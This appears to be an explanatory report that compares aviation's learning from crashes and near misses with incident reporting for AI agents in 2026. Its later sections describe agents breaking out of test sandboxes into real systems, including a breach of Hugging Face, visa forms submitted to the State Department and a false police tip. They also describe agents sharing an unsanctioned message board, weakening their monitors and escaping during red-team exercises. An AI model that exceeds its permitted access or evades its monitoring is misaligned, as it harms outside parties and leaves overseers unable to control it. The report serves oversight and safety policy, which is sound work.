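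The claim about crew training is plausible. The NASA centre that designed ASRS also held the 1979 workshop at which airlines discussed how to train captains to listen and first officers to speak up. The centre's researchers also had accident reports and simulator experiments, so ASRS was only one of their sources.

Some evidence suggests that fewer mishaps involved pilot error afterwards. *Pilot error in air carrier mishaps* (Baker, Qiang and colleagues, 2008) examined 558 US airline mishaps. The share that involved pilot error fell from 42% in 1983–87 to 25% in 1998–2002, while the overall mishap rate stayed fairly stable, so mishaps involving pilot error must have become about 40% less frequent per flight. Better training or new cockpit equipment could have caused this, and the figures don't separate the two.

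The sterile-cockpit rule forbids crews to do anything unrelated to flying the aircraft during critical phases of flight, which generally include everything below 10,000 feet except cruise. The crew who crashed at Charlotte in 1974 had been chatting about politics and used cars during the approach. The FAA didn't issue the rule until 1981, so the crash alone had not been enough to prompt it. ASRS reports may have helped by showing that other crews were distracted in the same way. Dozens of similar reports make it much harder to dismiss a crash as one crew's lapse.

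The claim about collision avoidance is the weakest. Engineers began working on it after two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in 1956, twenty years before ASRS opened. ASRS reports may have helped them develop it later by showing how often aircraft came too close and how crews responded to warnings.

CALLBACK also concedes that "incidents and accidents prevented are unknowable". This is true of any one report. If a pilot writes about a confusing chart and the FAA corrects it, nobody can say whether the next crew would otherwise have hit a mountain. Researchers could in principle estimate the system's overall effect by comparing accident rates with and without such a system, but in practice there are too few crashes to compare. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team's *2000–2022 Fatality Risk Pareto* (2023) puts US airline losses over those 23 years at 13.9 "full planeload equivalents",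 or 0.6 a year. Like Barnett and Wang's measure, this counts a crash that kills only some of the people aboard as a fraction of a planeload.

Suppose half the industry had a reporting system that halved its risk and the other half had none. Over ten years, the first group would lose about 1.5 planeloads of people and the second about 3. Nobody could tell that difference from luck, even though halving the risk would be an enormous success.

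### CAST's 83%

CAST has made the best-known claim about how much a safety programme achieved. The FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety* (2018) states that the fatality risk of US commercial aviation fell by 83% from 1998 to 2008, and credits CAST's work "along with new aircraft, regulations, and other activities". Others have been less careful. SKYbrary's *CAST Safety Enhancements Plan* attributes the fall to CAST's measures alone, and Aviation Week's *U.S. Safety Incidents Trigger Broad Search Of Possible Factors* calls CAST the main reason for the lower risk since the mid-1990s.

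Robert Matthews, an FAA analyst who took part, described the team's method in AeroSafety World (2007). The government and industry founded CAST in 1997, after 13 major accidents had killed 841 people on US airlines in 30 months. Its goal was the one that had prompted NASA's pilot survey, an 80% cut in the fatal accident rate within ten years. CAST worked as follows:

1. It listed the fatal accidents from 1987 to 1996, along with non-fatal ones that destroyed the aircraft, and sorted them by type.
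2. For each major type, a team studied accident reports in detail. The first team took ten crashes in which crews had flown a working aircraft into the ground. It reconstructed each sequence of events and listed 106 possible measures.
3. A second team kept the measures that seemed both effective and practical. It considered their cost, the time they would take and whether they needed new regulations.
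4. A permanent group of analysts scored each past accident by severity and estimated how much each measure would have reduced the risk of that accident.

In the last step, analysts calculated the percentage of total risk that the new measures would have removed. In a made-up example, three past accidents have severity scores of 1.0, 0.6 and 0.4, totaling 2.0. Analysts judge that the measures would have removed 80% of the risk from the first, 50% from the second and 25% from the third. The risk removed is 0.8 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 1.2, or 60% of the total.

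Using this method, CAST's analysts estimated that its measures had removed 73% of the risk by the end of fiscal year 2007. The figure is a judgement about how well the measures would have worked against earlier accidents, so it would be much the same however often airlines had crashed since 1997. Matthews also wrote that the risk of fatal accidents "declined 73 percent", which makes the estimate sound like a measurement.

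The origin of the later 83% figure is less clear. According to NASA, the airlines' trade association, a member of CAST, included it in a nomination for an aviation prize. Neither the FAA nor NASA gives the calculation. It can't be a simple comparison of 1998 with 2008, because no passenger died in an accident on a scheduled US airline in 1998. The figure may be an update of the 73% estimate or a decline measured from the bad years before CAST.

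A measured fall of that size is easy to produce by starting from an unusually bad period. The 13 major accidents in 30 months come to 5.2 a year, and the nine in the decade to 2009 come to 0.9 a year, a fall of 83%. The match with the measured fall is probably a coincidence, since the two counts may use different definitions. The industry founded CAST because it had just had an unusually bad run of accidents, and they would probably have become less frequent afterwards whatever it did.

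Flying also became safer worldwide, with risk roughly halving between 1988–97 and 1998–2007. If US risk would have halved anyway, from 100 to 50, CAST could be responsible for at most the further fall from 50 to 17. That would still be a considerable achievement, though new aircraft and regulations would share the credit.

Very little of that achievement came from near misses. CAST's early teams worked mainly from accident reports. The runway incursion team was the first to begin what Matthews called the "long-intended transition to incident analysis". The team proposed 22 measures, which CAST condensed into seven of the 65 projects it had developed by late 2007. The measures against unnecessary terrain warnings came only in 2009, after the period covered by the 83% claim. A 2016 joint document by the FAA and NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, describes studying past accidents as CAST's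 "historic" approach and looking for risks before an accident as the newer one.

By 2018 CAST had adopted more than 100 measures. The last 22, roughly a fifth of the total, used ASIAS data, which pools the airlines' reports and recordings. Those 22 probably account for less than a fifth of the lives saved, because the earlier measures dealt with the types of accident that had killed the most people.

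### The case for crashes and technology

On this view, aviation became safe because people investigated disasters thoroughly and engineers built machines that made the same disasters much less likely to happen again. Crashes prompted eight of the ten measures in the record, which supports this view. So does the fact that risk was already falling quickly in the 1960s, before the United States had a national reporting system.

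Terrain warning is the best example. Flying a working aircraft into the ground used to be one of the main causes of airline passenger deaths. AeroSafety World (2009) reported that, as of early 2009, no aircraft with a working modern terrain-warning system had ever crashed this way. That record later ended. In 2012, for example, a Sukhoi airliner on a demonstration flight hit a mountain in Indonesia after its captain switched the system off because he thought its map was wrong. But such crashes have become rare. TR News linked the low accident rate in the United States to complete radar coverage and software that warns of aircraft flying too low.

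A machine also helps every crew that flies with it, including crews who have never read a safety bulletin. This could explain why risk fell in countries without reporting systems.

The weakness of this view is that technology creates problems that crashes reveal too late. It took pilots' reports to draw attention to unnecessary terrain warnings near Oakland and elsewhere. Warnings don't help a crew that ignores them, as the crash in Indonesia showed, so part of the credit for terrain warning belongs to the people who kept it believable.

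### The case for near misses

One argument for giving near misses most of the credit is that a list of major measures leaves out many smaller ones. ASRS alone has issued more than 8,150 alerts, and airlines, manufacturers and airports have made many more corrections after events that never became public. If even a small fraction of these alerts and corrections prevented a crash, together they could have improved safety more than several famous inventions did.

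In a 2017 example from the FAA, an airliner landed on a taxiway at an airport without a control tower. The crew reported through their airline's Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP) that the taxiway lights were the only ones they could see. A flooded electrical box had put out the runway lights. Because the crew spoke freely, the hazard lasted only a short time.

Supporters can also point to the engines, which improved largely through failures that killed no one. They can also cite the 16 years after the Colgan crash, when US airlines became safer than they had ever been despite having few fatal accidents to study.

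However, nobody can check the central claim, because the number of alerts doesn't show how many recipients fixed the problem, let alone how many of those problems would have killed someone. Airlines also improved quickly in the decades before 1976 with much less of this information, which weakens the argument. Engineers were already studying non-fatal engine failures then, but that supports investigating faults in general, not the reporting systems that other industries want to copy.

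### The case for near misses as a successor to crashes

A third possibility is that aviation learned most of what it needed to know from crashes until they became too rare. In 1997 CAST could choose ten well-documented crashes of a single type and look for what they had in common. US airlines now have so few crashes that a similar team would have almost nothing recent to study, and each accident tends to differ from the last. Near misses and recordings of ordinary flights then become the main source of new information.

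CAST's history fits this well. It worked first on the three types of accident that killed the most people, then on rarer types, and turned to incidents as accidents became scarce. The years after 2009 also fit, because the United States pooled its data just as fatal accidents became rare, and safety kept improving.

It would also mean that different countries should do different things. In 2018–22, passengers in the third of Barnett and Reig Torra's three groups of countries faced 36.5 times the risk of those in the safest group. A country in the third group may gain more from adopting equipment and training that crashes elsewhere have shown to be necessary than from collecting reports of its own near misses. Barnett similarly suggested that such countries could catch up faster by applying lessons learned elsewhere.

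This account oversimplifies the early years. Pilots' reports were already contributing to crew training, and probably to the sterile-cockpit rule, when crashes were still common. The order of events would also look the same if technology had kept improving while near-miss programmes achieved little. The account still fits the evidence better than the other two if it is read as a shift in emphasis. It also depends on people acting on what they find, which they did not do at Washington.

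### What share the evidence supports

No percentage is defensible, but the death risk in each period can set a rough limit on how much near misses could have contributed if they mattered mainly in the later years. The calculation assumes that 1998–2007 was the last period in which most lessons came from crashes. The table applies the risk in three periods to 5 billion passengers, about the number who flew in 2025.

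| Risk | Deaths a year among 5 billion passengers |
|---|---|
| 1968–77 | 14,300 |
| 1998–2007 | 1,850 |
| 2018–22 | 365 |

About 11% of the fall, or some 1,500 deaths a year, came after 2007, and the other 89% came earlier. If near misses had caused all of the later improvement and none of the earlier, they would account for about a ninth of the lives saved. The true share could be lower, because new aircraft, training and equipment also helped after 2007, or higher, because near misses also helped before then.

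The later period looks far more important in proportional terms than in absolute ones. Passengers became 7.7 times safer in the earlier period and then another 5.1 times safer in the later one. Both ways of counting are valid. An industry that still has frequent disasters would care more about the 89% from the earlier period, since most of the lives it could save would come from fixing dangers it already knows about. An airline today has to reduce a risk of one in 13.7 million, and there are no longer enough crashes to learn how from them alone.

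## Reporting AI incidents in 2026

An AI agent is a program, built on an AI model, that carries out a long task by itself, for instance by running commands and visiting websites. No agent is known to have caused a disaster on the scale of an airliner crash, so developers who want to prevent one have to learn from smaller events. There were many in 2026, including several cases in which agents that a company was testing got into real systems belonging to someone else.

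TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* counts roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised actions during training or testing that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October. About half of these actions reached an outside party. The author, who co-founded a security company, thinks the true number of cases is probably above 80, but this is a personal tally.

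### How the cases came to light

The best-known case involved Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and data. According to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had detected a serious breach and that an AI agent had carried out the attack from start to finish. On 21 July, OpenAI said the attack came from its own agents. It had been testing how well its models could attack computer systems and had weakened their usual tendency to refuse such work.

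Some people objected to the word "rogue", which many news outlets used. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, quoted in Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack*, said the models had done what they were directed to do, with the access they were given. If she is right, the main fault lies in how OpenAI set up the test, and an investigator who described only the agents' behaviour would miss it.

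The table shows five of the cases, none of them Meta's. The details come mainly from TechRadar, *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), and *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026).

| What the agents reached | Who noticed | How long disclosure took | Who investigated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | Hugging Face | OpenAI identified its agents 5 days after Hugging Face announced the breach | OpenAI, the testing organisation METR, and later the EU |
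| Australia's Medicare statistics portal (OpenAI) | OpenAI | 84 days from the breach to telling the government, including about a month after OpenAI discovered it | OpenAI |
| Three companies, during a test by an outside laboratory (Google) | Unclear | About four months from a breach in May to Google's confirmation | Unclear |
| The US State Department's visa form (Anthropic) | Apparently Anthropic | About five months from the first application to public disclosure | Anthropic |
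| Philadelphia police, who received a false tip (Anthropic) | Anthropic | 72 days to notice, then some days to tell the police | Anthropic |

In the visa case, a model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of the form. The copy failed to load, so the model found the real form and submitted it, 20 times in all. The department processed none of the applications.

Google confirmed its case only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked about it. Fischer and Presta say Google waited nearly two months to tell the public, while in TechRadar's account the delay was about twice as long. Both could be right if Google learned of the breach about two months after it happened.

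Only Hugging Face is known to have caught the intruder on its own. The others mostly depended on a developer to find the event and tell them. OpenAI notified the Australian government by emailing a general public inbox, and later apologised for waiting until it had finished its own investigation.

Hoefer points out that a case like the one in Philadelphia involves at least three clocks. The model sent the tip on 18 July, Anthropic noticed in late September, and the police heard in early October. A law requiring developers to report within 72 hours of discovery would have shortened this delay of more than ten weeks by a few days, because nearly all of it came before Anthropic knew. The FAA's waiver for pilots addresses this problem by starting the 10-day clock when the pilot noticed the violation or should have noticed it. A similar rule would give AI developers a reason to check what their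 agents have done.

The NTSB can investigate a crash without the airline's permission, but the outside investigation of the Hugging Face case took place because OpenAI agreed to it. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 GovAI policy brief by Zaheed Kara, says such voluntary investigations produced concrete lessons but left important questions unanswered because their scope was limited.

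### The SAFE proposal

On 4 August, less than three weeks after Hugging Face's announcement, the Open Secure AI Alliance proposed a reporting system called the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). Nvidia had launched the alliance, a group of companies, in July, and it had more than 120 members at the time of the proposal. According to The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026), contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia, Red Hat and other members wrote the first draft.

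Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) describes what members would have to report. An event counts if an AI system gets into someone else's system without authorisation, breaches confidential information, or keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects it has no permission. Members would also report certain near misses. If the agent or the people running it believed the target was a simulation, that "may explain an incident", according to the draft, but members would still have to report it.

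Members would then have several deadlines to meet:

- They would tell affected organisations as soon as possible. Cybersecurity Dive adds that they would have 72 hours to tell customers about a credible exposure of their data.
- Within four business days, they would send SAFE a confidential first report.
- Within 30 days, they would publish a preliminary account of the facts, where appropriate. Security, legal and investigative reasons could all justify holding it back.
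- Within 90 days, they would report on what they had done to fix the problem.

They would also have to preserve evidence. TinyFish's *what the evidence list actually defines* counts nine categories, including the prompts given to the agent, the record of its actions, its calls to other software, its permissions and any human approvals. SAFE would look for failures that recur across companies and would recommend controls.

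The draft proposes that SAFE be neutral, with independent governance that represents the whole industry, so that no single vendor controls its findings. Government agencies could take part only as "non-controlling observers".

Axios found that the alliance offers companies no formal safe harbour, meaning legal protection from punishment or liability as a result of reporting. It is relying instead on security specialists' habit of sharing information about threats. Julien Soriano, a security executive at Nvidia, told Axios there had been "very little pushback", but that is weak evidence because the companies with the most to report hadn't joined.

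Justin Boitano, another Nvidia executive, said SAFE was modelled on ASRS. ASRS works from people's written accounts of events short of an accident, so Boitano was not quite right to say that its investigators can use flight-recorder data, nor is the Linux Foundation in describing it as a system for analysing flight accidents. SAFE mainly borrows ASRS's confidentiality and its emphasis on learning instead of blame. Its evidence rules are more like those of flight-data monitoring, and its deadlines are more like those of mandatory reporting.

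By the end of 2026 SAFE was apparently still a proposal, and there was no sign that it had begun to take reports. The Linux Foundation (2026), a non-profit that supports open-source software, announced on 14 September that the alliance had joined it. Tech.eu's *Nvidia defends open source AI alliance* (2026) reported in October that OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, the four companies in TechRadar's count, were not members. When asked why OpenAI was missing, Nvidia's Mark Weatherford said the foundation had a queue of hundreds of companies to vet. In December the alliance's partners contributed to a set of tools for testing models, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models*.

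### What the law requires

Fischer and Presta found no US federal law that clearly requires a company to report that its agents have broken into another system. Three states and the European Union have laws on AI incidents. The table compares their requirements with those of the White House and the SAFE draft.

| Rule | What to report | Deadline | Near misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | "Critical safety incidents" | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Not generally |
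| New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315, from the start of 2027 | Essentially the same | 72 hours | Not generally |
| EU AI Act | "Serious incidents" involving the most powerful general-purpose models | Without undue delay | Not generally |
| White House task force's demand, October 2026 | Incidents involving a developer's models | Immediately | Not stated |
| US federal guidance, 16 October 2026 | "Control incidents" | None, as reporting is voluntary | Yes |
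| SAFE draft | Unauthorised access and similar events | Four business days for the first report | Some |

No mandatory reporting rule has yet clearly applied to an agent that escaped from a test. According to GovAI, California officials said the Hugging Face breach did not meet the state's threshold. New York and Illinois will require faster reporting, but of much the same narrow class of events, so their rules would not have made a difference in that case either.

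It is less clear whether EU law required OpenAI to notify anyone. OpenAI did notify the EU's AI Office, which judged the information insufficient and opened an investigation. But the Act's definition of a serious incident covers death or injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of fundamental rights and serious harm to property, and the breach arguably caused none of these. The European Commission has said the term includes cybersecurity breaches, but that guidance isn't binding.

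These thresholds are close to aviation's definition of an accident, though the laws use the word "incident". Aviation law also requires accidents to be reported, but it extends that duty to certain serious incidents, and voluntary programmes cover everything less serious. The states and the EU have legislated mainly for the most severe events, of which there have been few or none.

The White House changed course during the autumn. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in September that the administration's plan for overseeing advanced models had no process for companies to publicly report incidents from before a model's release. The administration showed the plan to selected companies in August but did not let them keep a copy.

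In October, after Anthropic disclosed the visa applications, the president's new task force on AI said developers must immediately disclose incidents and repair any harm. It called this a national security duty, not a voluntary step, according to UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*, but there was no word on how anyone would check compliance or what would happen to a company that didn't report. Until the task force settles those points, the demand is weaker than it sounds. Jay Clayton, who heads the task force, has said it is considering mandatory rules. According to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*, the task force has 120 days from 4 October to send its recommendations to the president, so they are due by 1 February 2027.

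The federal guidance of 16 October comes closest to aviation's approach. Its publishers are the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* sets out its two main definitions. The administration calls AI "super intelligence", but in ordinary terms they are:

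- A control incident is an event in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits its operator set on the task or on human oversight.
- A control near miss is an event that did not become a control incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

A control incident need not affect anyone outside the company. If an agent gets past its limits but harms nothing, the guidance treats that as an incident, though an airline might call it a near miss. If an agent tries to get out and a firewall stops it, that would be a near miss under the guidance. The guidance therefore covers events at an earlier stage than any of the laws do.

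It leaves out agents that an attacker has tricked into misbehaving, for example with hidden instructions on a web page. Hoefer defends the distinction because these incidents have different causes from those in which an agent crosses a boundary unprompted. TechRadar calls the exclusion a blind spot for companies that might become victims. A reporting scheme could accept both kinds of incident and code them separately, as ASRS does with its many types of event.

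### The same steps in aviation

| Step | ASRS | Airline flight-data monitoring | SAFE draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | The person involved, or a witness | Nobody; the aircraft records its own flight | Mainly the organisation, with its agents' logs |
| Who receives it | NASA | The airline, and a gatekeeper who can identify the crew | An exchange run on behalf of the industry |
| What protection it offers | The FAA cannot use the report and usually waives the penalty | The FAA cannot use the data, except for crimes and deliberate acts | Confidentiality only |
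| Who publishes the lessons | NASA, in a public database and newsletter | Usually nobody outside the industry | SAFE, and the company itself where appropriate |

SAFE differs most from ASRS in how a report gets submitted. A pilot can report to NASA without asking her airline. SAFE's draft invites independent researchers to take part, but it is written mainly for organisations, whose lawyers and managers would presumably read a report before it went out. An engineer who saw an agent get past a control would need another way to report it if her manager thought it trivial. In 1974, United's warning about Dulles similarly stayed inside the airline.

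People also disagree about who should receive the reports. Gabriel Accascina, a former UN official, wrote CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*. He once reported himself to ASRS after clipping the corner of some restricted airspace. He thought he had clearance because another transmission had blocked part of the controller's message. He says he reported it because the report went to NASA, a public body with no power to punish him and no commercial interest in the outcome. He finds no comparable body in the SAFE draft.

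NIST would be the nearest American equivalent, since it writes standards and doesn't punish AI developers. But The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that the guidance also asks companies to share information with the NSA, an intelligence agency. Clayton, who is also director of national intelligence, has said the public wants to know that "the government is the cop on the beat". The FAA's first reporting programme drew few or no reports in 1975 because pilots saw the receiver as the police. Developers may see a channel that leads to Clayton's task force the same way, whatever NIST intends.

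Accascina wants reports to stay confidential but the lessons from them to be public. He argues that any exception should be narrow, documented and limited in time, and that the company concerned should not be the sole judge of whether publication is safe. Under the SAFE draft, some findings may be published subject to safety considerations, and he asks whose safety that means. The case for making lessons public is stronger for AI than for airlines, because anyone can download an open model and build an agent with it. People who do this would not see a warning that circulated only among SAFE's members.

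### Agent logs as flight recorders

Boitano's comparison with a flight recorder fits one part of the system well, the software known as a harness, inside which developers run an agent. The harness passes the model's commands to other programs, returns the results, and can log every step. An investigator can therefore read what an agent did, often in more detail than an aircraft's recorder provides, without relying on anyone's memory. A company could also search its logs for actions beyond a preset limit, such as any connection to an address outside the test, much as an airline searches for exceedances.

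There are four difficulties that airlines don't have, or have to a lesser degree:

- An agent may interfere with its own monitoring. TechRadar says agents have weakened their monitors in the past, and advises companies to treat an agent's account of itself as a claim and not as evidence. A better check is the log kept by the system that the agent reached. The federal guidance asks for logs that are hard to tamper with.
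- Investigators may not be able to repeat the event. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, which covers a workshop of more than 400 people, notes that AI systems may produce different outputs under similar conditions. This is one reason to preserve the model and the test environment, as the guidance recommends, along with the log.
- Ordinary security monitoring can miss what matters. It watches networks and user accounts, and may show nothing odd when an agent uses a valid password for a purpose that nobody intended.
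- There is no standard list of what to record. Aircraft of one type record the same values in the same way. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST plans to examine how companies should log what AI systems do, which could lead it to update its guidance on managing logs.

Logs also help only if someone searches them. Anthropic took 72 days to notice the false police tip, which suggests that nobody had set a limit that would flag such a message. In a comment on Accascina's article, a reader named Justin Flores claimed that Anthropic did not search its logs for such events until OpenAI had disclosed its own. If so, Anthropic acted only after OpenAI's disclosure, just as the FAA searched existing records for similar events only after the Kentucky crash. Requiring companies to keep logs, as SAFE would, therefore covers only half of flight-data monitoring, which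 also needs people whose job is to search the data routinely.

### Protecting a pilot and protecting a company

Flores also doubted that lawmakers would offer AI companies the kind of immunity that encourages pilots to report. Accascina replied only that SAFE would at least provide a common record. The doubt is reasonable, because a waiver for a company would differ from the FAA's waiver for a pilot in several ways.

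A pilot who misreads a chart may die with her passengers, so she has a strong reason to be careful even if the FAA never fines anyone. When an AI company's agent breaks into another firm's systems, most of the immediate harm falls on that firm. Fines and lawsuits may be the main thing that makes the AI company pay for the harm, and a waiver would remove part of that pressure.

"Inadvertent" is also harder to apply to a company. The FAA asks whether one person meant to break a rule. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI didn't intend its agents to attack anyone outside the test, but it did choose to weaken their refusals and test their ability to attack. In some of Anthropic's cases, according to TechRadar, a misunderstanding with a partner left the test machines connected to the internet while the models were told they were in an offline simulation. A court could fairly call that either an honest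 mistake by two engineers or a careless decision by two companies.

A pilot found to have committed a violation loses her waiver for the next five years. A large developer runs so many agents that it would probably lose such a waiver immediately. But if the waiver had no limit, the company could keep reporting the same failure and never face a penalty.

The FAA can encourage reporting by waiving a penalty, but US agencies have few penalties they could waive for AI companies. Fischer and Presta explain that the main federal law against hacking requires proof that someone intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, which is hard to show when an AI agent acted by itself. A company's lawyers are probably more worried about civil claims and investigations. Hoefer notes that a candid report may set out what engineers knew and which safeguards fell short, which would be as useful to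 a plaintiff or prosecutor as to a safety engineer. Congress would have to limit the report's use in court to protect it. That would go further than the rule for ASRS reports, which binds only the FAA.

The FAA's rule on flight data, which protects an airline only while it corrects the dangers it finds, is a better model for companies than the pilots' waiver. Two more conditions would answer much of the objection. The company would have to tell anyone its agents had affected, and the protection would cover only the report, so a victim could still sue over the event using other evidence.

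The public would give up the least by protecting reports of events that nobody else knows about, as with sole-source reports in an ASAP. A large share of AI near misses might be of this kind, because the only trace is often in the company's own logs. The share would be lower for events like the breach at Hugging Face, where the victim raised the alarm. A legislature could reasonably offer a safe harbour for near misses but not for breaches that an outsider reports first. Companies would then have a reason to report before the outsider did, which the rule should encourage.

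Most of what made ASRS work for pilots would apply to an individual engineer who reports a failure at her own company, since she has a job to lose and can't fix the problem alone. A law could protect her without promising the company anything.

### Proposals for a better system

GovAI makes seven recommendations to lawmakers in the United States and the EU. Each addresses a weakness that the 2026 cases exposed:

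- Extend compulsory reporting to near misses.
- Cover events during training, testing and internal use. All the cases in the first table happened during tests, before any customer was involved.
- Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses, so that they don't depend on the company's consent.
- Make it easier to tell whose agent was responsible. Five days passed before the public knew whose agents had entered Hugging Face.
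- Specify what data developers must preserve.
- Try out safe harbours for companies that report early and candidly.
- Make developers plan their repairs, check that they carry them out, and share the lessons across the industry.

People died after the warnings at Windsor, Ontario, and at Washington because nobody was required to act on what the organisation knew. The last item would address that failure, but it would also be the hardest item for SAFE to enforce, because SAFE has no power over its members.

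*General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) calls for better ways for outside researchers to report faults they find in AI systems. Many of these researchers stay silent because the law doesn't protect them, or they tell one developer when several have the same fault. The paper's proposals include a standard report form, legal wording that companies can adopt to protect honest research, and a coordination centre to pass each report to every company it concerns. The centre would give companies the kind of warning that TWA didn't receive in 1974.

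In 2023 Kris Shrishak argued that AI should copy aviation's voluntary, confidential and non-punitive reporting of near misses. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) examines nine safety-critical industries, including nuclear energy and healthcare, for guidance on how the United States should design a system for reporting AI incidents. Looking beyond aviation is useful because ASRS is unusual. It had a respected agency with no stake in enforcement and a large workforce with licences to protect, and AI does not yet have either.

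### Objections to voluntary schemes

The simplest objection is that the companies that matter most can stay out. OpenAI and Google signed the open letter that led to the alliance behind SAFE, but neither had joined the alliance by October. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, distinguishes information sharing, which can be informal and rests on mutual agreement, from incident reporting, which it calls a formal notification. SAFE sets deadlines, as a formal reporting system would, but its membership is voluntary, as in information sharing.

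A deeper objection is that AI companies may lack a pilot's reason to report. Flores pointed out that controllers and radar can detect a pilot's mistake even if she doesn't report it, so she gains by reporting first. An AI company may be the only one that knows about an incident. He gave the example of ROME, an agent at the Chinese company Alibaba. A firewall flagged its activity, which the team at first took for an ordinary security incident. The company mentioned it in the middle of a long research paper that the press overlooked for months.

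Mandatory reporting may produce shallower reports, as Reynard warned, and a company that must report within 72 hours will be tempted to send whatever its lawyers consider safe. But Denmark's 2001 law suggests that AI regulators can both require companies to report and protect them when they do.

A compulsory scheme also needs a way to detect companies that don't report incidents. GovAI notes that the public learned of the 2026 cases from independent researchers and government evaluators as well as from developers and the firms their agents had breached. These sources could reveal unreported incidents, as radar does in aviation, but only if a firm that finds unfamiliar activity in its logs can tell that an AI agent caused it and whose agent it was.

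## What AI warning shots can and cannot teach

Whether AI developers can use the incidents of 2026 to prevent a disaster depends on how far AI meets the conditions under which aviation learned from its near misses. Aviation's record suggests six:

- Many similar flights. Crews fly the same approaches in the same types of aircraft thousands of times, so analysts can compare like with like.
- Slow change. An airliner type flies for decades, so most of what crews learn about it this year will still be true next year.
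- A record. The crew survive to explain what happened, or the aircraft has recorded it.
- Shared causes. Small failures and large ones can come from the same fault, like the chart that both the United and TWA crews misread.
- Someone able to act. The FAA can change a procedure or order airlines to replace a part.
- Time to act. Six weeks passed between the two flights near Dulles, and almost two years between the two DC-10 door failures. Lion Air had one night.

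### How frontier AI compares

Frontier AI, meaning the most capable current models, easily matches aviation in the number of trials. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* notes that Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs before it announced on 30 July that its model, Claude, had broken into three organisations. If each break-in happened in a single run, a random check of 1,000 runs would have had about a 98% chance of missing all three. Developers can therefore find rare failures, but only if they search nearly all their runs.

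AI runs vary more than approaches to a runway because developers keep changing the tasks, tools and permissions. But several companies' models escaped in much the same way, during security tests whose boundaries failed. Analysts can learn from that pattern as they would from repeated pilot errors caused by a badly drawn chart.

AI changes quickly. OpenAI wrote in July that its earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction, but a newer model often kept trying and looked for ways to act outside its sandbox, the restricted environment it was supposed to stay in. The uneventful runs with the earlier models were therefore little evidence of how the new one would behave. The pace is also increasing. According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), METR estimated from Anthropic's internal data that the company's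 models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier.

Developers keep detailed records but don't always read them. In May and June, OpenAI began training several research models with reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behavior earns a reward as a model attempts tasks. OpenAI had not enabled communication between agents in many of the training environments, but the agents ended up sharing a message board. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that this went on for months and that OpenAI detected it only after the attack on Hugging Face. METR later estimated that only about 75% to 94% of the internal agent traffic from OpenAI's more capable models was eligible for monitoring, according to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system*.

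The developer of an open model may have no record of an incident. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, point out that developers can't easily observe incidents on other people's machines. They think a worm demonstrated in June at the University of Toronto is more worrying than the Hugging Face breach. The worm used publicly available models and changed its strategy as it spread between devices.

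There is some evidence that small and large AI failures share causes. One of the models that OpenAI was training when the message board appeared later drove the attack on Hugging Face. The agents' unauthorized communication may therefore have been a precursor to the attack, and an investigation in June might have led OpenAI to tighten its controls before July. Nobody knows whether a catastrophe would share causes with smaller failures, because there hasn't been one to compare them with. A model that escapes because an engineer left a connection open may have little in common with one that conceals what it is doing.

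AI developers have more power to act than most people in aviation. OpenAI can stop a training run without first persuading an airline, a manufacturer and a regulator, though TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that a kill switch failed in September. Outsiders have much less power, because no US agency has established authority to halt an unsafe AI product the way the FAA can ground an aircraft. The decision to stop therefore usually rests with the company that would lose money by stopping.

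### The case for learning from small failures

An AI developer can repeat a near miss, which an airline cannot do. Suppose an agent gets past one control during a test and a second control stops it. The developer can restore the same model and starting point, isolate the entire test from the outside world, remove the second control and run the task 1,000 times. If the agent completes the break-in 20 times, the chance of a break-in without the second control is about 2%, and probably between 1% and 3%. An airline with 200 near misses a year might need decades to learn how often one of them ends in an accident.

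A repair can also spread much faster in AI than in aviation. When a company corrects a model that runs on its own servers, every customer gets the corrected version at once, whereas Air France had to replace its pitot tubes one aircraft at a time.

Developers also have plenty of failures to study. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that by October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity tied to its agents. Developers don't have to wait for failures to happen, because the agents that create the danger can also find weaknesses quickly. In September, OpenAI set teams of agents to attack its own research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws and used them to leave their sandboxes, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI repaired the flaws before it restarted training.

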